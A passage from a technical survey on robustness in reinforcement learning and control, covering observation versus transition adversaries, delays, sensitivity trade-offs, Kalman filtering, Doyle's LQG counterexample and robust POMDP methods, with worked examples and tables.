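A policy can be perfectly robust to false readings and still fail when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a working state, and its policy takes the same action whatever it observes. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10. No false reading can lower this, because β(s) is 0 everywhere. Now suppose each step has a 0.1 probability of sending the agent to a state where it earns nothing and cannot leave. The value then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so it falls to 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

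A policy can also be robust to a wide range of transition kernels and still earn nothing when its observations are perturbed. Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step the agent earns 1 if it presses the button that matches its current room. The buttons don't affect which room comes next. A policy that always presses the matching button has a value of 10, whether the rooms alternate, stay the same or change at random. If an adversary makes each room look like the other, the agent presses the wrong button every time and earns 0.

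| Policy | No error | Worst false readings | Worst transitions considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action everywhere | 10 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Match the button to the room | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The two-room example is consistent with the proof that every observation adversary is also a transition adversary, because the proof requires the rewards to change along with the transition kernel. In the example, the false readings cause harm only through the rewards, and the guarantee over switching patterns assumes fixed rewards.

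One could instead build the reward into the state. A correct press would lead to a lit version of the next room, which pays 1, and a wrong press to a dark version, which pays nothing. Rewards then depend only on the state, and swapping the agent's view has the same effect as a kernel that always leads to a dark room. The original guarantee does not cover this kernel, because it covered only changes in which room comes next. So even a large uncertainty set covers a sensor fault only if it contains the changes that the fault would cause.

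### Why the reduction fails for the best policy

Replacing an observation adversary with a transition adversary gives the right value for a fixed policy, but it can give the wrong answer when designers are looking for the best policy, because false readings also hide information.

Suppose each of the two rooms is equally likely to come next, and the adversary can report either one. If it always reports the same room, the readings give the agent no information. No policy, even one with memory, can then press the correct button more than half the time, so the best worst-case value is 5. An agent that chooses its button by tossing a coin achieves this value.

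Designers who modeled the sensor fault as uncertain room-switching would get a best value of 10, because the agent would still see its true room. If they instead replaced the fault with an action adversary of strength 1, the button-matching policy's β(s), they would get 0, because that adversary can press the wrong button whatever the agent intends. The second estimate is too low because the agent can lower β(s) by changing its policy. If it chooses a button by coin toss whatever it sees, β(s) falls to 0 and the observation adversary can't influence its choice.

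In a robust MDP, the agent can choose an action for each true state separately, but under false readings it must use the same action probabilities in all states that could produce the same reading. This is why the ring of three states has no policy that is best from every starting state, while every (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP has one. The conflict disappears in the restricted setting of Li and colleagues, where the adversary may confuse only states that share a best action.

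### The cost of computing an attack and a defence

McMahan and colleagues show that hidden information also makes a good defence hard to compute. Their adversary can interfere at four points in each time step. It can move the environment to a different state, falsify the agent's observation, replace the agent's action or change the agent's reward, choosing each change from a permitted set.

For a fixed policy, a single *meta-MDP* can represent all four attacks, with the adversary as its decision-maker. Each step of the original process becomes four stages, in which the adversary sees and may change the state, then the observation, then the action, then the reward. The meta-state records what has happened so far within the step, which is all the adversary needs to know. Rewards arrive only at every fourth stage, so the meta-MDP uses a discount factor of γ^(1/4), which compounds to γ over a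 full step.

The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem if the rewards take finitely many values or the adversary cannot alter them. Standard planning algorithms can therefore find the strongest attack in polynomial time. This holds for any mix of the four attacks, including false observations combined with altered states. An adversary that does not know the environment can learn the same attack by watching and interfering with the agent as it acts.

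Defence is harder. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the adversary can falsify observations, even if neither side uses memory. Their proof starts with any partially observable MDP in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s). They define a fully observable MDP with the same dynamics and an adversary that must report o(s) in state s. Defending against this adversary is the same problem as acting well in the partially observable MDP, which earlier researchers had proved NP-hard.

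The adversary in this proof has no choices to make. The problem is hard only because the agent must act without knowing its state, and it would still be hard if the false readings were perfectly predictable and did not come from an adversary. The proof also covers random observations, because one can include the observation in the state, which makes the model modestly larger. The same step turns uncertain observation probabilities in robust POMDPs into uncertain transitions.

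If the adversary cannot falsify observations, and the agent otherwise sees the full state, the defence problem becomes a game in which the two sides take turns and both see the position. For action attacks in a task of fixed length, the agent can work backwards from the last step:

V_h(s) = maxₐ min over a' in B(s,a) of { r(s,a') + Σₛ' P(s'|s,a') V_{h+1}(s') }

Here h is the step number and B(s,a) is the set of actions the adversary may substitute for a. This is a robust Bellman update in which the adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. A similar calculation handles altered states and rewards. McMahan and colleagues prove that the agent can find an optimal defence in polynomial time, both for tasks of fixed length and for discounted tasks against an adversary whose only aim is to minimise the agent's return.

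They illustrate the attacks on a grid of 100 cells. The agent has 20 steps to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The adversary can act only in two regions, near the top-right and bottom-left corners, where it faces no other limit.

| Policy and attack | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal policy, no attack | 3 |
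| The same policy, altered state | 0 |
| The same policy, false readings | −100 |
| The same policy, replaced actions | −160 |
| Defence policy, strongest attack | 3 |

The ranking of the last two attacks on the ordinary policy by damage fits the reduction. An adversary that freely controls the actions can cause any action that false readings would, so it must do at least as much damage. False readings can only trigger actions that the policy takes in some state. Altered states do little damage only because of this particular grid, where the agent could leave the lava immediately after the adversary put it there. The defence policy avoids both regions by taking an equally short path between them. Its result therefore shows how much damage a defence can prevent when a safe route exists, but not how well an agent can act on readings it cannot trust.

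### Constant delays

For one pair of errors, observation delay and action delay, the equivalence is exact in both directions, even for the best policy. With an observation delay of k steps, the agent sees the state from k steps ago. With an action delay of k steps, each command takes effect k steps after the agent gives it.

Suppose a robot's observations arrive two steps late. When it chooses its action for step 5, it knows the state at step 3 and remembers the actions it took at steps 3 and 4. Now suppose its observations are immediate but its commands take effect two steps late. It must choose its action for step 5 at step 3, when it knows the current state and the two commands waiting to take effect at steps 3 and 4. The robot has the same information about the same decision in both cases, so any rule for one kind of delay also works for the other and produces the same behaviour.

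Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, reduced MDPs with delays to MDPs without delays by enlarging the state to include the actions chosen since the last observation. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) includes a similar theorem for action delays. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same enlarged state for both observation and action delays and notes that the two add up, so two steps of observation delay and three of action delay are equivalent to five steps of either.

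Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove the stronger result that every policy under one kind of delay has a counterpart under the other that gives every sequence of states, actions and observations exactly the same probability. The best achievable return is therefore the same, for tasks of any length and for teams whose members have different delays. The equivalence still holds when searching for the best policy because agents lack exactly the same information under both delays, which is not true of a false reading and a changed kernel.

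The theorem assumes that each delay is constant and that both systems start alike. With an action delay of two steps, the system needs actions for the first two steps, before any new command can take effect. Sintes and colleagues require the agent to choose those actions in advance, using the same initial information as an agent with delayed observations. A robot that stands still until its first command arrives does not meet this condition, and the difference may matter on a short task.

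The methods for uncertain transitions also apply to the MDP with enlarged states, but the number of states grows quickly. With five possible actions and a total delay of five steps, each original state has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of waiting actions.

Learning is also harder with delayed actions than with delayed observations. Many algorithms adjust the value of an action according to the reward that follows it. Under an action delay, the next reward comes from a command the agent gave k steps earlier, so a standard algorithm credits the wrong command. Sintes and colleagues correct this by delaying each update until the command has taken effect. They also avoided the problem by training a policy with delayed observations and then running it with delayed actions. This worked without further training on a simulated task in which several walkers must coordinate.

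## Results from control theory on sensor noise and model error

Control theorists studied both sensor noise and model error decades before deep reinforcement learning. Control theory is the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, which means measuring what a machine does and correcting it accordingly. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) lists weakening disturbances as a benefit of feedback and feeding measurement noise into the system as a drawback. In a linear system, where doubling an input doubles its effect, one short equation links the two.

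### One loop, two errors

Suppose a motor holds a robot arm at a set height, and a load would make the arm sag by 10 cm if the motor did not react. The controller measures the sag and pushes back with enough force to raise the arm by nine times the measured sag. The sag y then satisfies y = 10 − 9y, so the arm settles 1 cm too low. If there is no load but the height sensor reads 10 cm too low, then y = −9(y + 10), and the arm settles 9 cm too high.

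In general, let G be the loop gain (here 9), d the disturbance and n the sensor error. Then y = d − G(y + n), and solving for y gives

y = S d − T n, where S = 1/(1 + G) and T = G/(1 + G)

The two fractions add up to 1 for any controller (S + T = 1). Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, derives the same identity for systems with many inputs and outputs. A controller that cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size therefore passes on nine tenths of the sensor error. Lowering G to 1 would let through half of each.

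A small S also reduces the effect of some model errors. If the motor delivers only half the force its designers expect, G falls to 4.5 and the sag grows from 1 cm to 1.8 cm. With the same motor, a controller that had no sensor and applied a fixed push calculated to cancel the load would leave the arm 5 cm low, though it would be immune to sensor errors.

### Separating the errors by frequency

Real loops react with a lag, so G depends on how fast a signal oscillates. At each frequency, G is a complex number whose size gives the amplification and whose angle gives the lag. S + T = 1 holds at every frequency, so where |S| = 0.1, |T| lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Lanari points out in *Performance* that |S| and |T| need not add up to 1. If the lag makes each correction arrive at half strength in the wrong direction, G is −0.5, S is 2 and T is −1. The loop then doubles disturbances and passes on the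 sensor error in full.

Designers work around the conflict by making G large at low frequencies and small at high ones. Loads and slopes mostly change slowly, while much sensor noise is fast jitter, so the loop suppresses the effects of loads and slopes and responds little to the jitter.

Model error falls on both sides of this divide. Johansson, in *Control Theory and Practice*, notes that T determines robustness to unmodelled dynamics as well as to noise. An example is an arm that flexes although the model treats it as rigid. If the true loop gain is G(1 + Δ), then

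1 + G(1 + Δ) = (1 + G)(1 + TΔ)

A stable loop therefore stays stable under any stable model error Δ for which |TΔ| is below 1 at every frequency. Where |T| is 0.1, the error can be almost ten times the response the model predicts. The loop needs a small S at low frequencies to handle a weak motor and a small T at high frequencies to handle unknown vibrations.

The separation has a drawback, which engineers call the waterbed effect. *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) gives Bode's result that the logarithm of |S|, integrated over all frequencies, is zero for loops that have no unstable parts and whose gain falls off fast enough. If a designer holds |S| at 0.1 up to 10 radians per second, the loop must amplify disturbances at other frequencies. The amplification is a factor of 3.2 if it is spread evenly over the next 20 radians per second, or 1.6 if it is spread over the next 50.

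A controller also can't use frequency to reject a slow sensor error. A GPS offset that shifts a car's measured position into the next lane for a minute lies in the frequency band where T is close to 1, so the car follows it. An observation adversary can choose such an error.

### The Kalman filter

Instead of acting on raw readings, a controller can first estimate the state. The Kalman filter does this for linear systems whose noise variances the designers know. It predicts the state from the model, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

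estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

*The Kalman Filter* gives the one-dimensional gain as K = P/(P + r), where P is the variance of the prediction error and r is the variance of the measurement noise.

Take a random walk, in which a position changes at each step by a random amount with variance q, the process variance. A reading reduces the error variance from P to Pr/(P + r), and the next move adds q. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* works with the same recursion. In the long run P stops changing, so P² − qP − qr = 0 and

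P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

| Process variance q | Measurement variance r | P | Gain K | Estimate when the prediction is 0 and the reading is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.618 | 6.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.70 | 0.270 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.92 | 0.916 | 9.16 |

When a sensor reading is far from the predicted position, the right correction depends on which error caused the gap. The estimate should stay near the prediction if the sensor is noisy, but move most of the way to the reading if the position itself changes unpredictably.

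Confusing the two cases greatly increases the error. With q = 1 and r = 10, the right gain gives a mean squared error of 2.7, and the gain meant for the opposite case gives 8.5. With q = 10 and r = 1, the right gain gives 0.9 and the wrong one 11.6. The second mistake, using too low a gain, is worse because a filter that copies each reading never has a larger error variance than the sensor, while the error of a filter that ignores its readings grows without limit.

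A long record of readings can show which error occurred, but a single reading cannot, because random sensor noise has usually gone by the next reading, whereas a real movement persists. This test fails for a reflection from a glass panel, which also persists.

### Doyle's counterexample

Process noise is random variation within a known model. The Kalman filter's predictions assume that this model is correct, and in 1978 John Doyle showed that a controller using the filter can become unstable when the model is only slightly wrong.

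In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the plant (the system being controlled) is linear, the noise is Gaussian with known variances, and the goal is to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost on the state and the control effort. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies to that estimate the feedback that would be optimal if the state were observed perfectly. In continuous time with perfect observation, this feedback has a guaranteed *gain margin*, meaning that the loop stays stable if the plant responds more than half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is in the loop.

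The proof is a plant with two states, x₁ and x₂, and a control input u:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w, y = x₁ + v

The designers believe that m, the strength of the input, is 1. The process noise w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is now a weight on the state. The optimal feedback multiplies each estimated state by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's gain for each state is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). For the loop to be stable with the true m, two conditions must hold, among others:

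1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The first condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, an input 5.6% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. The limit falls to 0.7% with q = σ = 100 and to 0.01% with q = σ = 10,000. The second condition sets a lower limit on m, which also approaches 1 as q and σ grow. Since d and f are always above 4, a 6.25% increase makes the loop unstable for any choice of q and σ.

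The filter calculates the effect of every command with m = 1. Any effect beyond that calculation enters its estimate as if it were noise, and the controller responds to the false estimate with another strong command.

The counterexample shows that no margin holds for every LQG controller. Many individual LQG controllers have good margins, and Doyle advised testing each design. For the plant in the example, designers can recover most of the margin of the perfectly observed case by tuning the filter for a large fictitious noise that enters through the control input, although the controller is then no longer optimal for the real noise. The example therefore does not prove that designers must choose between the two kinds of robustness for this plant. The sensor noise is random with known statistics, so the result concerns optimality under noise, not defence against an observation adversary.

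Such fragility can also arise when the controller observes the full state. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time plant whose optimal controller has full state observation but tolerates ever smaller errors in gain as the penalty on control effort shrinks. The classical guarantee applies to continuous time, but learned policies nearly always act in discrete steps.

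### The same fragility in learned controllers

An LQG problem is also a partially observed reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the negative cost. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used this to test whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They discretized Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and set both the state weight and the process noise to 1,000. With the optimal controller, the system became unstable if the plant's gain rose by 0.07% or fell by 2%.

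They then searched for a controller with four parameters, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best one scored about 8% worse than the optimal controller and tolerated a rise of 1.1% and a fall of 3.7%. This made it slightly more robust than the optimal controller, but still too fragile to use on a real machine. The search used exact rewards and gradients instead of estimates from trial runs, so the fragility came from the objective, not from a shortage of data.

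Adding process noise during training made the margins smaller. This follows from Doyle's formulas, in which a larger σ raises d and so lowers the limit on m. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that process noise enters the loop from outside, whereas model error changes the loop itself.

Their remedy is to multiply the control input by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn at random between −b and b for each run. This is domain randomization of a single parameter. As b went from 0 to 0.4, the margins grew and so did the cost under nominal conditions. Although the method optimises an average, it nearly guards against the worst case here, because an unstable loop has infinite long-run cost. A controller that is unstable over any band of gains within the range therefore has infinite average cost, although random draws can miss a narrow band.

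They repeated the test on a simplified flexible aircraft, with a policy too simple to represent the optimal controller. Some of the 25 training runs still produced controllers with margins of little more than 1%, while others produced much larger margins with similar returns. Policies with nearly equal returns can thus differ widely in robustness, and return alone is not enough to identify the more robust one. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) therefore proposes experiments for estimating the gain and delay margins of systems without a model directly from data.

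Fragility also increases the data needed for learning. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that learns a linear controller from a fixed, sufficiently large dataset, for the worst plant close to a given one. In their variant of Doyle's example, σ is both the sensor noise variance and the penalty on control effort, and the bound is proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)) for N recorded runs. If σ is a hundred times smaller, the learner needs a thousand times as many runs for the same excess cost, even though the best achievable cost barely changes. If the designers also fix one actuator strength at a value that is off by ε, the excess cost scales as ε²/σ^(3/2), and more data does not remove it.

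### The cost of robust state estimation

A filter can also account for false readings that are not random. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) let an adversary see the noise and then add a perturbation with total norm up to ε to a series of measurements. They look for the linear estimator with the smallest expected squared error under that attack. This estimator is generally less sensitive to its measurements than the Kalman filter.

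The random walk with q = r = 1 shows the downside of this. Suppose the adversary can shift only the latest reading, by up to 1. If the estimate's error would otherwise be e, the attack raises the squared error to (|e| + K)², so a lower gain K limits the damage. The table gives mean squared errors for the Kalman gain and for a gain close to the best one under this attack. The last column has no attack, but the true process variance is 10 instead of the assumed 1.

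| Gain | No error | Latest reading falsified | Process variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 0.62 | 1.78 | 2.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 4.63 |

The lower gain reduces the error by 13% under attack but raises it by 17% in normal conditions. It also more than doubles the error when the position is more volatile than the designers assumed, because an estimator that gives less weight to its sensor relies more on its model.

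Zhang, Lee and colleagues find that the trade-off is worst when *observability* is poor, meaning that large differences in the state produce only small differences in the measurements. The filter must then amplify those small differences, which also amplifies any false signal. A small neural network's trade-off curve roughly matched that of the linear estimators, though the attack on the network was only approximate and may have understated its error. In a simulation with slowly oscillating sensor drift, the robust filter clearly beat the Kalman filter, which was the best of the four filters tested when there was no drift.

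*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also considers an adversary that perturbs the state but not the sensor, to represent model error. The robust estimator keeps the form of a Kalman filter but assumes a larger prediction error. In one dimension this raises the gain, whereas defending against false readings lowers it.

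The analysis also extends to control, where a similar trade-off arises if the control input has little influence over some part of the state. When a controller had both weak influence and poor observability, the two problems compounded. In a simulation, a controller balanced a pole using a camera. The lower the point on the pole that the camera tracked, the less information its images contained about the state, and the more ordinary performance the controller had to give up for robustness.

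## Guarantees that cover both errors at once

Suppose a self-driving vehicle plans to pass a concrete barrier with half a metre to spare. Its makers prove that it clears the barrier if its position reading is off by up to 0.3 metres, and separately that it does so if a gust pushes it up to 0.3 metres sideways. If both errors shift it 0.3 metres towards the barrier, it ends up 0.6 metres off its line and hits it. Both proofs are correct, but each assumes that the other error is zero, which leaves the whole half metre for its own. A joint guarantee has to divide the margin between the two errors, for example into 0.3 metres for the sensor and 0.2 for the wind.

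Parts that each work as designed can also make each other worse. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits the steering rate at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle cannot steer fast enough to follow the path, so it drifts towards the barrier and brakes. Braking lowers its speed, which tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

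### A joint bound for a fixed policy

The simulation lemma extends to both errors with little extra work. Let β again be the largest total variation distance by which a permitted false reading can shift the policy's actions. Let δ be the largest distance between the true and the nominal kernel for any state and action. Now couple a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. From the same state, the two runs take the same action with probability at least 1 − β. If they do, they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that they separate in one step is therefore at most

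1 − (1 − β)(1 − δ) ≤ β + δ

Putting β + δ into the simulation lemma gives, for rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the state,

loss ≤ γ(β + δ)/(1 − γ)²

With β = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the policy loses at most 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. If the agent can recover from mistakes, so that no two states differ in value by more than 5, the bound falls from 198 to 9.9.

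β must hold in every state that the agent can reach under the true kernel, including those into which a robot slips on a waxed floor.

Although the bounds for the two errors add up, the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. The vehicle at the barrier, for example, loses nothing when either error occurs alone but loses everything when both occur. This is consistent with the theorem, because even a slight change in continuous steering or position can give a total variation distance of 1, which makes the bound useless. Engineers therefore cannot test a policy against each error separately and treat the sum of the two measured losses as an upper limit on the combined loss.

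### Robust POMDPs

A tighter guarantee needs a model that includes both errors. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation after each action, such as a scanner reading, instead of the state itself. The probability of each observation depends on the state. The agent chooses actions based on its past observations and actions, which it can summarise as a *belief*, a probability for each state.

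A *robust POMDP* specifies ranges, rather than exact values, for the transition and observation probabilities. At each step the agent picks an action, and nature picks probabilities from the ranges. Chance then determines the next state and observation, and the agent updates its memory. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return under nature's worst choices.

Suppose the corridor robot goes forward from cell 7 and its scanner then reports a door. In the nominal model, *forward* succeeds with probability 0.9, and the scanner reports a door with probability 0.95 in cell 8 and 0.05 in cell 7. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the robot has reached cell 8 are the odds from the movement, 9 to 1, times the odds from the reading, 19 to 1. Now suppose the success probability may be as low as 0.5, and the scanner's probabilities of reporting a door may be as bad as 0.8 in cell 8 and 0.2 in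 cell 7.

| Error allowed for | Odds from the movement | Odds from the reading | Chance the robot is still in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 19 | 0.6% |
| Observation | 9 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Transition | 1 | 19 | 5.0% |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 20% |

If the robot turns right whenever it gets this reading, the sensor error alone adds about 2 percentage points to its risk of scraping the wall, and the slippery floor alone adds about 4. Together they add 19 points, because the robot can use accurate readings to compensate for a slippery floor, or good grip to compensate for a sensor error, but has neither when both problems occur.

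Remembering earlier readings reduces the risk. If the robot waits and gets a second door reading, the worst-case odds rise to 16 to 1 and the risk falls to 5.9%. A third reading brings it to 1.5%. This assumes that each reading is wrong with probability at most 0.2, whatever the earlier readings were. A reflection from a glass panel breaks the assumption because it makes all three readings wrong. The designers would have to include the panel's presence in the hidden state to cover that fault.

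### Turning observation uncertainty into transition uncertainty

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, show that a robust POMDP needs only uncertainty about transitions. They add the latest reading to each state, so cell 8 with a door reading and cell 8 with a wall reading become separate states. The agent sees the reading exactly but doesn't see the cell. If *forward* succeeds with probability p and the scanner detects the door with probability h, the robot moves from cell 7 to the state "cell 8, door" with probability p × h, so uncertainty about h becomes uncertainty about this transition.

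The cell is still hidden, so the methods for robust MDPs do not apply directly. The conversion also multiplies the number of states, by at most the number of possible readings.

Designers have to keep track of the factors behind each product. With p between 0.5 and 0.9 and h between 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of "cell 8, door" lies between 0.4 and 0.855, and that of "cell 8, wall" lies between 0.025 and 0.18. If the designers keep only these two ranges, nature may pick 0.4 and 0.18. The detection rate is then 0.4/0.58, or 0.69, which is below the minimum of 0.8 they intended. The guarantee is valid but pessimistic. The construction of Bovy and colleagues avoids this because it lets one underlying variable set several transition probabilities.

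### Fixed and changing nature

In an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with discounted rewards, the worst-case value is the same whether nature chooses the transition probabilities once or at every step. Bovy and colleagues prove that the two values can differ under partial observation, even with (s,a)-rectangular sets. In their example, the agent can guarantee a return of 66⅔ if nature must keep its first choice, but only 65½ if nature may change it. The gap arises because an agent with partial information acts on its past observations, and nature can exploit this by choosing different probabilities after different histories. Nature gains nothing from memory when the agent sees the state, because the agent then needs no memory either.

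In their delivery drone example, a dented blade calls for a fixed nature and wind calls for a changing one. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one.

The guaranteed return also depends on the order of moves, as it does in s-rectangular robust MDPs. In one example, it falls from 150 to 30 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing.

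Published methods differ on these points, and the difference is often unstated. Of six methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, four assume a changing nature that sees the agent's action, and two assume a fixed nature that moves first. One of the four is presented as a method for a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the changing version. That mismatch is safe for a designer worried about a dented blade, because a guarantee against a changing nature also covers a fixed one. Using a fixed-nature guarantee for wind is not safe, because wind changes.

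### Controllers with finite memory

Finding the best policy for a POMDP over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case, even when all the probabilities are known. Most methods therefore search for a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. For example, a controller that turns right after three door readings in a row only needs to store the current count.

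Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, compute such controllers in four steps:

1. They combine each state of the model with each memory state of the controller, so that a policy without memory on the combined model is a policy with memory on the original. The values must satisfy a Bellman inequality for every kernel in the uncertainty set, which gives infinitely many constraints.
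2. They use linear-programming duality to replace these with a finite number of constraints.
3. The remaining problem multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown values. They approximate each product by a linear function near the current guess.
4. They solve the resulting linear program and compute the new policy's exact worst case. If it has improved, they keep it and repeat.

The guarantee comes from the exact check in the last step, so errors in the approximation can't invalidate it. But the search may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

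Their spacecraft example contains both kinds of error. The craft follows one of 36 orbits, observes its position only roughly, and must switch orbits to avoid other objects. The probabilities that a switch succeeds and that the craft locates an object correctly can each lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. The largest version has 349,480 states, including five memory states. In a sample run, its controller switched orbits 4 times, compared with 17 for a controller without memory. For policies that ignored the uncertainty, the chance of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points under the least favourable probabilities.

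In a second example, with 476,009 states, an aircraft must avoid an intruder. The intruder's position is known only to within 300 feet, the aircraft's pilot responds with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and the intruder's accelerations are uncertain. The algorithm found policies within minutes, with guaranteed success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for three ranges of intruder behaviour. The paper lists the highest figure for the widest range, which looks like a slip, because a guarantee for a wide range also holds for any narrower range inside it. A policy computed for the narrowest range had a success probability of only 0.55 on the widest.

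In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) found that giving this method more memory states can worsen its result, because the optimiser has more variables to handle. They instead train a recurrent neural network and extract a controller from it, so they don't have to fix the memory's structure in advance. They then compute the controller's exact worst case, pick a POMDP from the uncertainty set that produces this worst case, and train the network further on that POMDP. The network may get worse from one round to the next, so they keep the best controller found. On four benchmark problems, training on these worst cases gave more robust controllers than training on fixed or randomly chosen POMDPs from the set.

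Uncertainty can also take the form of a finite set of possible models instead of ranges. For example, a robot may face any of many obstacle layouts. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) seeks one policy that performs well on every POMDP in a large finite set. The main difficulty is that a policy tuned to one POMDP can fail on another, so the method must repeatedly and efficiently find the POMDP on which the current policy performs worst.

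Like KL sets, all of these methods for ranges leave out any outcome that the nominal model rules out, such as an unexpected stairwell.

### Robust POMDPs as games

Two papers from 2026 explain why general solutions are out of reach. An (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set with flat sides has finitely many corners, and every distribution in it is a mixture of them, so nature's choice of a distribution is the same as a second player's random choice among corners. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that such robust POMDPs and two-player games with hidden information can each be translated efficiently into the other. The result covers logical goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger forever. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for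 rewards, including risk measures such as CVaR.

Because the translation works in both directions, robust POMDPs inherit the difficulty of the games:

| Question | State observed | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid a danger with certainty? | linear time | exponential time |
| Can it avoid the danger with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable |
| Can it guarantee more than a given expected discounted return? | in NP and coNP | undecidable |

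A problem in both NP and coNP has short, quickly checkable proofs for both yes and no answers, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these two problems. Discounted rewards are more tractable than the table suggests, because an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed return as closely as desired. It fails to settle the question only when that return exactly equals the threshold. The reward question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, though still hard.

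These results concern finding the best policy. Checking a given finite-state controller against a changing nature takes only polynomial time, so it is much more practical to find a controller by any available method and then certify it.

### How far an observation model may drift

Designers often have a policy but no ranges for the observation probabilities. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a finite-state controller and the largest acceptable loss. They look for the largest drift d such that the loss stays acceptable whenever every observation probability is within d of its nominal value. A larger d allows more possible observation probabilities, so the worst case cannot improve as d grows, and they can find the limit by bisection. They try d = 0.5, move to 0.75 if the controller passes or 0.25 if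 it fails, and continue until the interval is tiny.

To evaluate each d, they split a time step into a movement and a reading, with separate probabilities for each. Nature then cannot exploit products of ranges to choose an impossible sensor. The tolerable drift varied enormously between standard test problems:

| Problem | Drift allowed for a 5% loss | For a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger: listen, then open the door without the tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 |
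| Baby: decide when to feed a baby that may be hungry | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| RockSample: find valuable rocks with a noisy sensor | 0.141 | 0.706 |

A single accuracy requirement for sensors would thus be too strict for one task and far too lax for another. The right requirement also depends on the policy. In a factory example, one inspection policy relied on a 99% accurate machine, while another was designed for one that was about 90% accurate. Each passed about 1 in 100 faulty parts under its own model, but the second tolerated much more additional inaccuracy.

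For a changing nature, the largest problem had 16,385 states and a controller with 47 memory states, and took about 31 minutes on a desktop computer. A fixed nature is harder because the same observation probabilities must apply in every memory state. With a fixed nature, the computation took about three and a half hours on a problem with 6,273 states, and ran out of memory on a Tiger problem with only 14 states because more of its probabilities mattered.

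A rover example shows why a changing nature can do more harm than a fixed one. The rover can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. It measures size first and then texture. If the sand is large and angular, the rover drives into it after reading either "large" and "smooth" or "small" and "angular". A changing nature can make "smooth" more likely after a reading of "large" and "angular" more likely after a reading of "small", while a fixed one must use the same error rate for texture in both cases. The difference was small in this example. For a 10% loss, the allowed drift was 0.101 against a changing nature and 0.108 against a fixed one.

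Kraske and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are exact, so their limit does not cover changes in the dynamics, such as a waxed floor. But the method they use to evaluate a policy when observation probabilities can change over time also accepts ranges for the transition probabilities. Designers could repeat the bisection for several sizes of transition error and plot the largest observation error tolerable at each, much like dividing the half metre at the barrier between the two errors.

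### Reachable sets in continuous systems

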